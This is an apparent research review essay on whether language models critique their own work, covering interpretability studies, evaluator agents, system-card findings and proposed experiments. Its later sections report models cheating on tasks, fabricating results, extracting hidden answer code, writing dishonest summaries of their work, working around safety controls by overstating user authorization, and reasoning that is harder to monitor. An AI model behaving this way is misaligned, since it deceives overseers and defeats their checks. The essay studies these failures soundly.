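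Networks can also collapse for reasons unrelated to reward. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies small sets of "keystone neurons" whose removal makes a language model collapse completely. Removing the neurons with the largest parameters does some damage but doesn't reproduce the collapse. A set of neurons can therefore pass controls much like those of Xu and colleagues just by being essential to everything the network does.

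To show that the value neurons are more specific than this, Xu and colleagues compared reasoning with factual recall. They switched off the value neurons in the second layer and tested the model on five sets of questions:

| Test | Kind of task | Intact | Value neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition math | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Science reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
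| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The model could still recall facts about as well as before, so the network had not stopped working altogether. This is the best evidence in the paper that the neurons have a specific function. But a math solution can run to hundreds of tokens, while a factual answer may need only a few. If general damage made the model go wrong on 0.3% of tokens, it would spoil about 59% of 300-token solutions and only 1.5% of five-token answers, so it could produce much the same results. A long task that requires little evaluation, such as copying a passage, would be a better comparison.

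In another experiment, Xu and colleagues switched off the top 20% of value neurons in early layers, and a dopamine neuron in a later layer lost its usual pattern of peaks and dips. Switching off a random 20% of neurons barely affected it. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of neuron form a connected system. Removing just 1% of the value neurons had already severely impaired the smaller model's math, so it isn't surprising that removing 20% disturbed activity in later layers.

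Xu and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary rather than conclusive and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on a different batch of answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons also overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, so removing them could be harmful whatever they represent. The researchers thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't report its results. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they say the interventions confirm a specific tie to reward.

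The first confound is a general problem with finding neurons this way. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), which examines a similar claim about neurons linked to false answers, points out that activations are often strongly correlated. A probe can therefore pick out a few neurons that predict well when other sets would have done just as well. Even so, when Xu and colleagues kept the top 1% of neurons, a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning shared about 44% of them, compared with about 1% expected by chance. This suggests that the signal was present before reinforcement learning, although more than half of the selected neurons differed.

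The missing experiment would turn the value signal up or down without destroying it. If the neurons serve as a critic, lowering the signal in the middle of a sound solution should make the model stop and go back, and raising it after a mistake should make the model carry on. Xu and colleagues call this kind of steering a natural next step. Related work has begun at New York University. *How's it going reinforcement learning in language models* summarizes a paper Andy wrote with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, and a reader's comment on the summary mentions steering experiments that measured sentiment and backtracking. A direction that makes a model backtrack would count as a critic only if it also responded to real errors when nobody was steering the model.

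### Temporal-difference signals in Llama

Researchers looked for temporal-difference errors in language models before they looked for dopamine neurons in them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a small game described in its prompt. The model chose left or right, arrived in one of two places, chose left or right again and received a reward. It played 30 rounds, the first seven with random moves, and its prompt included the earlier rounds and their rewards. It often learned the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

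The researchers compared Llama's choices with those of simple learning programs, including one that considered only immediate rewards. The best match was Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it by the temporal-difference error after every move. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for latents that followed the Q-learning program's errors. The best one, partway through the network, had a correlation of 0.58 with them. It jumped when the game's rules changed and the reward no longer fitted the pattern of earlier rounds.

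When the researchers set that latent to zero, Llama played significantly worse and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Making the latent strongly negative also weakened the signals for value and temporal-difference error later in the network. In a second experiment, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning program on a five-by-five grid. Switching off four latents of this kind reduced its accuracy, while switching off latents unrelated to the error made very little difference.

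This answers the objection better than the value neurons do. The intervention was much smaller, and behavior changed roughly as expected, since a player that can't register surprise should learn less from its rewards. Notably, Llama developed these latents from training to predict text. The control is not very demanding, however, because a latent unrelated to the error may also be unrelated to the game.

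The larger limitation is that the game supplied the rewards as numbers in the prompt, which Llama compared with its predictions. A model that checks its own proof has no such number and must estimate whether the last line helped. The experiment shows that a language model can compute and use a temporal-difference error when it has feedback. An internal critic could use that error, but the experiment doesn't show that the model produces the feedback needed to compute it.

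### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The clearest case of a network that evaluates its own plans comes from outside language models. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban by reinforcement learning. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but cannot pull them, so a careless move can make a puzzle unsolvable. "Model-free" means the network's designers had not given it an explicit model of how the game responds to moves. The network is recurrent, meaning it passes its activations back to itself, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move.

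The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets before the player had moved. They became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five moves before starting, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

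To test whether the player used these plans, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route, which the player normally took, and a long one. They then changed its activations, adding the direction that means "never" to squares on the short route and an arrow that pointed down the long one. After this change, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when choosing where to walk, depending on the layer they changed, and in 56% to 81% when choosing where to push a box. Random changes of a similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already reported that changing the plan in a network of this type changes its moves. It also found that the network sometimes puts off irreversible moves, which gives it more time to improve its plan.

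These interventions show that the plans guide behavior. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is less direct and consists of examples. In one example, the map first showed an obvious but blocked route for a box, then replaced it with a longer route that worked.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how such a change can happen in another Sokoban-playing network, working out part of the calculation from the network's weights and activations. Certain groups of activations, one for each direction, represent a box's future path. The network extends these paths step by step, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. At an obstacle, the activations become negative. The same weights that extend a path then carry the negative value back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets a different route replace them.

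This comes close to an internal critic for this narrow task, because the negative value tracks a real fault and changes the plan, and nobody instructed the network to review anything. Judging a proof is much harder, since a false step in an argument isn't visible the way a wall on the board is. Sokoban networks can also revise a plan over many rounds of computation without writing anything down, an advantage ordinary language models lack.

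### Whether the critic is a separate part

If a model had a separate critic, researchers could remove it without harming the actor. The model's first attempts would be as good as before, but it would stop correcting the bad ones. Damaging the actor should leave the model able to tell good work from bad.

None of these studies shows a division between actor and critic in a language model. Removing the value neurons ruined the work itself. The latent in Llama responds to rewards that the game announces, and switching it off impaired the choice of moves, which is the actor's job. The latents that McKenzie and colleagues switched off in their steering experiments are somewhat closer to a separate critic, but most of the restarts still happened without them. Probes, Gnosis and POISE can't answer the question, because researchers built the part of each that turns the signal into a judgment.

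The Sokoban network's evaluation can be traced, but it uses the same weights that build the plan, so removing those weights would remove the planning too. This suggests that looking for a separate critic may be a mistake. A language model might evaluate its work in a similar way, with signs of trouble directly shifting the probabilities of the next token and no component used only for evaluation. Such a model could meet the definition of an internal critic without containing a part that an engineer could extract and deploy as a critic.

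## What deployed systems show

Companies' accounts of their products give some indirect evidence about whether models check their work unprompted, because how much a separate critic improves a model's work depends partly on what the model already catches alone. Companies also publish their test results for new models in documents called system cards, and outside users report how the models behave on long jobs.

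### An evaluator for long programming jobs

The full version of the Anthropic engineer's system for web applications uses three agents. A planner turns a request of a few sentences into a specification, a generator writes the software one feature at a time, and an evaluator tests it. Before coding a feature, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. For one stage, which included a level editor for a video game, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator also grades each stage on broader standards such as functionality and code quality. If any grade is below a fixed minimum, the generator has to revise its work.

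Anthropic's engineer asked this system to build a program for making simple video games, and gave the same request to Claude Opus 4.5 working alone. The solo version looked finished, but the characters didn't respond to the controls because the code connecting the characters to the rest of the game was broken. The full system produced a game the engineer could play, but it cost more than 20 times as much.

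The evaluator can't explain all of this difference, because the full system also used far more computation and had a planner that expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features. Still, the model working alone delivered a program whose main function didn't work, a fault that anyone could have found by pressing a key. Either it never tested that function or it didn't act on the result.

The engineer's web design experiments suggest another reason for caution about how much the evaluator contributes. Both agents had the same four grading criteria in their prompts, and the generator's designs were better than those made without the criteria even before the evaluator had graded anything. Huang and colleagues had found the same thing with *Self-Refine*, where a clearer first prompt improved the results more than the feedback did. Later rounds generally raised the scores, but the engineer regularly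 preferred a middle version to the last one, so the evaluator's judgment still differed from the engineer's, even though the engineer had tuned it.

### When the evaluator stops being worth its cost

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this project. The engineer then stopped dividing the work into stages and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished building. The evaluator had become unnecessary for tasks that the new model handled well alone, but it still found real faults in harder parts of a job.

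One of the harder jobs was building a music production program, which took about four hours and cost $124. The generator tested the program's built-in assistant before handing the work over. The evaluator then found that users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

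In the engineer's results, Opus 4.6 needed less outside criticism on some tasks, either because it checked its work more carefully or because it made fewer mistakes to begin with. As with prompted review, the evaluator would find fewer faults in both cases, so the results don't show that the model had started to criticize itself.

OpenAI's published figures for a different kind of imposed critic fit the same pattern. Auto-review, a safeguard in its coding product Codex, judges whether an agent's proposed actions are safe, not whether its work is correct, and can deny them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, gives failure rates on an internal safety test in which agents operate a computer. Auto-review lowered the rate from 22.0% to 4.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, removing about 80% of the failures, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra, removing 25%.

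The reviewer had fewer of Astra's failures to catch and also caught a smaller share of them. The failures that remain in a careful model may be the hardest for a reviewer to recognize, as Song and colleagues found when they improved the model that wrote the answers. However, OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks in the test, and with rates this low, a few cases could account for the difference.

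A reviewer's verdict also has no effect if the agent finds a way around it. To test whether Astra would do this, OpenAI made Auto-review easy to evade and set tasks that were impossible without evading it, but Astra never tried to get around a denial.

### A grader that sees only the finished work

Anthropic also sells an imposed critic as a feature of its service for running agents. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) explain how it works in *Outcomes*. A developer writes a task description for a writing agent and a *rubric* for a grader. The rubric lists the criteria for judging the result. The grader uses the same model and tools as the writer, but it starts in a fresh session each time and can't see the writer's reasoning. It gives a verdict on each criterion. If the work fails, the writer receives the grader's explanation and revises, by default for up to three rounds.

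A grader of this kind tends to approve everything unless the rubric prevents it. If the rubric only requires the report to cover a topic, the grader can find a paragraph on that topic and pass the report without opening any sources. Nowicki and Bhat therefore recommend criteria that the grader can meet only by producing evidence, such as a particular figure or a page it has fetched. They also recommend anticipating the writer's shortcuts and listing minor matters for the grader to ignore.

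The worked example is a short report on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The task listed seven topics, one of which was the finances of a named charging company. The rubric went further and required the company's net profit or loss from its most recent annual or quarterly report, with a citation to that report on the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The grader also had to open every cited page, search it for the quoted words and decide whether they supported the claim.

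The grader rejected the first draft because it described the fees that power companies charge for peak demand without giving a figure, and because it cited a news article for the quarterly loss of a company called EVgo. The writer added a figure and replaced the news article with a document from the SEC's website. The grader rejected this version too, because the document was a press release that EVgo had filed with the SEC. The writer then cited data from EVgo's annual report, and the grader approved the work after about 13 minutes in total.

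The second revision improved the evidence for a claim without changing the claim. Both the rejected press release and the accepted annual report gave EVgo's 2024 loss as $126.7 million. The better source helps a reader who wants to check the number, but the grader hadn't found a factual error.

The grader also seems to have missed a fault. The rubric required the company's *most recent* report, but the grader approved the 2024 figure in a run that took place in May 2026. Listed companies in the United States report every quarter, so EVgo had almost certainly filed several newer reports by then. A critic given an explicit written criterion may still not apply all of it.

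Nowicki and Bhat argue that giving the rubric to the writer can't replace a separate grader, because a writer that has judged its work successful won't reopen its sources. This is plausible, but they describe a single run and don't compare the two arrangements. In *Cross-Context Review*, a fresh session alone made little difference. The Outcomes grader also gathers evidence again from the sources, and Kamoi and colleagues found review most reliable under that condition. Because the grader runs on the same model as the writer, it will probably share some of the writer's errors where no source can settle the question.

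### Checking that nobody asked for

Some reports describe models checking their work without being prompted to. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, who reports that Fable 5 verifies its fixes although nothing in Claude Code's prompting asks it to. Cherny is well placed to know whether a hidden instruction calls for a check. But this is an employee's impression of a new product, and it doesn't cover how often the model checked or how often checking helped.

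Anthropic's own records of the same network are much less favorable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes what Anthropic found in 886 sessions of internal use. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. We can't tell from the number of sessions how common these failures were, but the model can evidently verify a fix in one session and omit an equally easy check in another.

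Opus 5, another Claude model, has the opposite problem. It checks its work without being asked, but some of the checking achieves nothing. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic lists this unproductive self-verification among the model's weaknesses, along with a tendency to build more than the task requires.

An internal critic has to check where errors are likely. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models do much of their rechecking on easy problems, where there is little to fix. The reports on Claude suggest that agents doing real work also misdirect their effort, though these reports cover different models and tasks from Kang's study. To measure this, Anthropic would have to publish how often its models check faulty work and how often they check sound work, as Kou and colleagues did for the word "wait".

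### Admitting a failure and finding one

Several system cards report tests of how honestly a model describes its own results. In one Anthropic evaluation, a model has to summarize a coding session in which tests fail and some features are missing. Digital Applied (2026) reports that, in the June 2026 card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

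This is a large improvement, but only in reporting. The failed tests are already in the session, so the model doesn't have to discover that anything is wrong, and the request for a summary gives it an occasion to mention them. A model can be honest about the faults it has seen and still not look for others, which may explain why the same card also describes 886 sessions in which Mythos 5 skipped easy checks.

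Later cards report further progress of this kind. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim it had completed a task. Anthropic also found rare cases in which the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made misleading claims about its own capabilities in 4.2% of cases on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

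Models still overrate their work when it can't be checked quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the November 2026 card on an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to plan scientific projects. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the 16 hours allowed without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 did. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of ideas that were only small variations on existing work, and misjudged which technical details mattered.

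The same network does very well on problems with checkable answers. The evaluation group METR, quoted by thezvi, notes that according to Anthropic, an early version solved a clear majority of research tasks that each represent about a month of academic work. So its poor judgment of novelty didn't reflect low general ability. Whether an idea is new depends on what other people have published, which a model can't check by rereading its own proposal.

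When a model overrates its own work, favoritism toward its own name is probably not the main reason. *Section 4b*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Claude models graded conversations with and without a label that named Claude as the author. The label changed the scores given by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

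That result doesn't conflict with *Verification Mirage*, where models were lenient toward their own wrong answers, probably because they lacked the relevant knowledge rather than because they recognized the answers as their own.

### An investigation that reversed its own conclusion

The most detailed public case of a recent model correcting a large piece of its own work comes from a July 2026 test by SentinelLABS, the research group of the computer security company SentinelOne. The group tested whether AI models could keep an investigation accurate as new evidence arrived. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* reprints the group's account.

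The subject was fast16, a malicious Windows program from 2005 built to sabotage software that engineers used for high-precision simulations, including those of nuclear weapons. It contains 101 rules that recognize patterns in another program's code, and many of them change that code. SentinelLABS had already investigated fast16 and knew what a good analysis should find. Earlier models working alone had at best mistaken it for a rootkit, a tool that hides malicious software. Most human experts also reached that conclusion first.

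The researchers divided the investigation into eight stages and gave the model new files or claims at each stage. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in each of its three runs. In one run, it applied the 101 rules to a larger collection of software. Some rules matched code in LS-DYNA, the engineering package that fast16 targets, but others matched code in two unrelated applications, MOHID and PKPM. Sol proposed that fast16 might be a general tool for making programs compatible rather than for sabotage.

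The matches were real, but Sol's explanation for them was wrong. Sol then checked whether the matching rules would produce a meaningful series of changes. They did in LS-DYNA, but in the other two programs they produced only scattered fragments, often because a rule had matched ordinary code common to many programs. Sol withdrew its hypothesis but kept the measurements. It restored the earlier explanation and marked the abandoned one as history so that later stages wouldn't rely on it.

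The evaluation identified a real error and changed what the model did next, which meets two of the conditions for genuine self-critique. It is less clear that the correction began without an instruction, because one stage existed to test whether the model would recognize MOHID and PKPM as unsuitable targets. The scaffold also loaded a written method for analyzing software and required evidence for every claim. SentinelLABS credits Sol with correcting itself but reports that people exposed important blind spots during the runs.

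Sol had new evidence when it revised its conclusion, because it could run the rules against real programs and look at the results. So this wasn't intrinsic self-correction either. The correction is impressive as research, and it resembles good scientific practice more than a model rereading its answer.

SentinelLABS found smaller corrections in models that didn't finish the task. GPT-5.5 repeatedly rejected edits that would have improved a count while making its reconstruction of the code less accurate, but it never got past the first stage. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further. In one case, an Opus model tested a speculative connection and rejected it, but both versions tended to declare work ready before fixing visible defects.

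According to SentinelLABS, the completed runs stood out for how far each correction spread. When Sol withdrew a claim, it looked for every conclusion and file that depended on it, repaired them, and ran a check that could have proved the new version wrong. In any long job, correcting one sentence does little good if ten later conclusions still rest on the error.

Sol also criticized its own checks as well as the work they had approved, which bears on recursive critique. After it declared some work complete, a review found serious problems. Sol then examined why its quality control had missed them and changed the procedure, for example by recording digital fingerprints of files even in routine operations. But the review had exposed the failure first, and SentinelLABS doesn't report how often Sol questioned a check that nobody else had found fault with.

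The evidence comes from few runs, only one of which used the open model GLM-5.2. SentinelLABS cautions that examining the completed runs can't explain why the others didn't finish. SentinelOne's later notice, *AI vs AI*, reports that two of six model families completed the benchmark, so the ability isn't unique to Sol.

### Selected cases and hidden reasoning

Other observers saw GPT-5.6 Sol behave very differently. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that the model in some cases cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had previously tested. Whether Sol seems to correct its mistakes or hide them therefore depends on whether one reads only about fast16 or only about the cheating.

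Cheating also makes self-correction hard to count, because an agent that revises its work until it passes a test may have found a way to pass without repairing the fault. In one of METR's tasks, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's (2026) estimate of Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that the model completes half the time.

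METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. They probably also affect how often it checks its work. Cherny's observation comes from Claude Code, the 886 sessions from Anthropic's internal work, and the fast16 case from a scaffold that demanded evidence for each claim. Because these settings differ, we can't compare these findings as if they measured a fixed property of each model.

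Companies also decide which observations to publish. They include some unflattering ones, such as Anthropic's description of Mythos 5's skipped checks and OpenAI's disclosure of the fabricated results. But when a company chooses five cases to describe in detail, readers can't tell how common such cases are. Measuring that would require a sample of ordinary sessions in which someone had independently identified the wrong steps.

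Another problem with companies' own tests is that the model may recognize them. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might check its work more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

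Reading a model's raw reasoning traces could settle some of these questions. METR received Sol's before the model was released, but ordinary users don't get them. Even with full access, the traces of newer models may reveal less. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and partly to its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. If Astra catches an error during a step it doesn't write down, a reader of the trace will see only the corrected work.

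## Tests that would tell an imposed critic from an internal one

A correct answer looks the same to a reader whether the model made no mistake, the model caught its own mistake, or a hidden reviewer caught it. To find out which happened, an experimenter has to change one part of the system and see whether the corrections stop. The table lists six ways to do this. A real system can contain both kinds of critic, so the results may fall between the two columns of predictions.

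| Test | If the critic is imposed | If the critic is internal | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the review step | Corrections stop | The model still corrects some errors as it works | Users, if they control every step; otherwise the developer |
| Spend the review's compute on fresh attempts | Accuracy falls if the criticism was useful, and holds if only the extra compute was | Accuracy holds, because each attempt includes the model's own checking | Users |
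| Attribute the same work to the model or to someone else | The model finds errors in work it receives for review, but not in its own unfinished work | The model finds them in both | Users in part; the full version needs special access |
| Plant errors of graded subtlety, along with harmless edits | Without a review, the model treats faulty and sound work alike | Without a review, the model fixes most obvious errors, fewer subtle ones, and rarely changes sound work | Users |
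| Look for an internal error signal before any written doubt | No signal predicts revision until a review begins | A signal predicts which errors the model will revise | The developer, or anyone with an open-weight model |
| Disable that signal in the writing model | A separate reviewer's corrections continue | Unprompted revision falls, while ordinary performance holds | The developer, or anyone with an open-weight model |

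### Removing the review step

The simplest test is to run the same tasks with and without the review. As with prompted review, the change in final accuracy isn't enough to interpret the result, so the experimenter also needs to count the known errors the model corrects as it works.

Removing a reviewer often removes more than its criticism. If the reviewer ran the code, for example, the writing model may no longer get the evidence from those runs. If the writing model's prompt still mentions a reviewer, the model may leave the checking to that reviewer, and the test will understate what the model can do alone. A leftover instruction to check the work would make the test overstate it.

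### Spending the same compute on fresh attempts

Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls: a draft, three critiques and three revisions. Any gain over a single call might come from the criticism or from the extra computation. A fairer test would compare Self-Refine with independent attempts that use the same total computation, where software picks the most common answer.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made this comparison on two sets of math problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Mirzaei counted every token each method generated, including critiques, and compared the method with majority voting given the same number of tokens. In 36 comparisons, no method did significantly better than voting, and in ten the method did significantly worse. Voting did better in all 18 comparisons in which the model inspected its own output, though not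 always significantly.

One of these experiments separates judgment from computation especially well. Mirzaei had the model write eight solutions, then chose a final answer from the same eight by asking the model to pick the best or by counting votes. On competition math, the model's pick was right less often than the vote, by 11.3 percentage points for the smallest model, 17.3 for the middle one and 1.3 for the largest, though the last difference could easily be chance. The smallest model was hardly judging, since it picked the first solution on the list about three quarters of the time.

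Other papers have compared revision with fresh attempts in programming. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) gave small coding models up to eight retries when a program failed. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five attempts at each of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to repair real Python bugs and let the model retry with or without a record of the failure. In math and science, *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reported the opposite of Mirzaei's result.

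| Study and setting | Held equal | Fresh attempts | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzaei: 7B model, competition math, Self-Refine | Tokens written | 73.0% | 66.7% |
| Verma: 1.5B model, short programs, test output shown | Number of retries | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| Verma: 7B model, same task | Number of retries | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Wang and colleagues: terminal tasks, no test results | Number of attempts | 72.3% | 69.3% |
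| Wang and colleagues: terminal tasks, test results shown | Number of attempts | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Ye and colleagues: bug repair, record of the failure shown | One retry | 29.8% | 39.2% |
| Sharma and Chopra: Qwen3-235B, competition math, six steps | Token limit | 30.0% | 76.7% |

The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Verma's smallest model scored 12.2 points higher when it repaired its programs using real test output than when it didn't retry, but 6.1 points lower than when it made fresh attempts. When the model could see its failed program, 33% to 68% of its retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Real test output helped no more than simply telling the model that the program was wrong.

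Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar effect in larger reasoning models. In both math and programming, independent attempts beat revision when the number of solutions was the same. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to the prompt did no harm, so prompt length was not the cause. The models thought for less time when they could see an earlier solution, and their new solutions were less varied. On math, simply asking the models to answer again worked better than asking them to find and fix problems.

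The results from Wang and colleagues are harder to interpret, because the model used its own judgment both to revise an attempt and to choose among fresh ones. Without test results, the model picked what it judged the best of its five fresh attempts. A random pick would on average have done no better than a single attempt, which scored 68.2%, so the model's judgment accounts for the rise to 72.3%. That judgment was more useful for choosing among attempts than for revising one. When the models could see test results, revision did better than fresh attempts, as we would expect if a critique's reliability comes from outside information. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, likewise found that repair using real error messages does better relative to resampling in more capable models.

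In the bug-repair study, the 9.4-point gain from seeing a record of the failure was not statistically significant. Ye and colleagues also found that retries that included earlier test output more often failed other tests that a correct fix would pass. A comparison that uses only the tests for the original bug can therefore make revision look better than it is.

Sharma and Chopra found that revision beat independent attempts in 43 of 45 settings, but they limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens. A model that revises in six steps can carry its reasoning from one step to the next, while an independent attempt has to finish within the limit. Some of the very large gains may therefore come from longer thinking rather than criticism. Letting every attempt run until it finishes would help separate the two.

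None of these comparisons settles whether a model has an internal critic, because a fresh attempt includes whatever checking the model does unprompted. To test for an internal critic, an experimenter would stop the model at its first answer and spend the saved tokens on new attempts. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B early, which lowered its accuracy, but they didn't spend the saved tokens on new attempts. If new attempts recovered the lost accuracy, the model's later checking would be no more useful than resampling.

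### Changing whose work it is

Another test presents the same faulty work to a model as its own or as someone else's. Tsui ran this test with planted errors and found the blind spot, but the design also changed whether the model had to begin a new reply.

An experimenter could avoid that difference by putting the work in a user's message both times and changing only a label that attributes the draft to the model itself or to a colleague. This would test whether the model favors its own work, but not whether it checks an answer it is still writing, so the experimenter needs both versions.

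### Planting errors and harmless edits

An experimenter can measure how well a model's checking tracks real errors by planting errors that range from obvious to subtle. In code, an obvious error might be a misspelled variable name that crashes the program, and a subtle one might affect only dates in leap years. The experimenter should also make harmless edits to other files, such as renaming a variable throughout, to count false alarms.

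Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, ran a prompted version of this test. They showed Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. They measured how well it told right answers from wrong ones with d′, the statistic that Kou and colleagues used for the word "wait". d′ was 5.08 when the wrong answers were unrelated to the question, 2.57 when they were plausible, and only 1.67 when the model judged its own answers. Gemma accepted 98% of its own right answers, but also 68% of its own wrong ones.

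Even plausible planted errors can therefore overstate how well a model catches its own errors. A partial remedy is to plant mistakes that the model made in earlier runs. The model may also detect the edit itself, for instance if the scaffold reports that a file has changed. Comparing against harmless edits helps here too, because the model would have the same reason to suspect them.

### Measuring monitoring and control separately

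A model that leaves a planted error in place may have missed it, or may have noticed it and done nothing. Psychologists call noticing an error *monitoring* and acting on it *control*. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists error monitoring and error correction as separate abilities to measure. For each finding, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) examines what the model monitors, how researchers know, and whether the result controls what the model does next.

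Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on 524 questions. After most answers, the model had to choose whether to keep or withdraw what it had said. The main measure is

P(withdraw | wrong answer) − P(withdraw | right answer).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with an average difference of 39.4 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even though it was almost always right on most tasks. Anyone who counted only how often it withdrew wrong answers would have mistaken this for careful self-criticism.

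On another set of questions, the model could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn at most half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. But Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit. Answering directly earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is above one half, so Sonnet may have had little reason to ask for a hint or decline.

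Models can also correct errors without detecting them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can replace a wrong answer by solving the problem again. A count of corrected answers therefore doesn't measure criticism unless the experimenter also checks what the model noticed.

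Monitoring and control may belong to different parts of a system. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a scaffold that decides whether to retry or stop based on judgments the model makes before and after each attempt. Removing the scaffold would stop the retries but leave the model's ability to judge intact.

### Finding a signal before the first written doubt

Asking a model about its own state reveals only what it can report. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An and Xiong, 2025) found that models could learn to report and control some of their activations, but probably only a small subset. Researchers with access to the activations can look for an error signal directly. They would record the activations just after an error, before the model writes "wait" or expresses any other doubt, and train a probe on them to predict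 whether the model will revise. The probe would be convincing only if it did better than predictions based on the problem's difficulty, the text so far and the model's output probabilities.

The study of Gemma's trivia answers comes close to this test. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the activations at the line break right after each answer. The request to check the answer came later in the text, so it could not have affected those activations. A probe on them predicted which wrong answers the model would flag and which it would accept, with an AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best prediction from the model's stated confidence and output probabilities. Gemma then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged, but only 27% of those it had accepted.

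This is good evidence that monitoring can begin without an instruction, but not that control can, because the prompts told Gemma to check its answer and then answer again.

The same study shows how a probe can mislead. The researchers disrupted the model's representation of the answer, which destroyed its ability to detect errors, and then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring them at the line break in a middle layer recovered about 74% of the ability. Restoring them at the next token recovered none, although a probe could read the signal there too.

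### Disabling the signal

If a signal drives self-correction, switching it off should reduce revision without making first attempts worse. McKenzie and colleagues came closest to showing this. When they switched off 26 latents, restarts fell by a quarter, and first attempts scored 27.4 out of 100, compared with 26.3 with the latents on. But steering had already pushed those attempts off topic, so the scores don't show how well the model does ordinary work with the latents off. The value neurons that Xu and colleagues studied clearly fail this part of the test, because switching them off made the model's math collapse.

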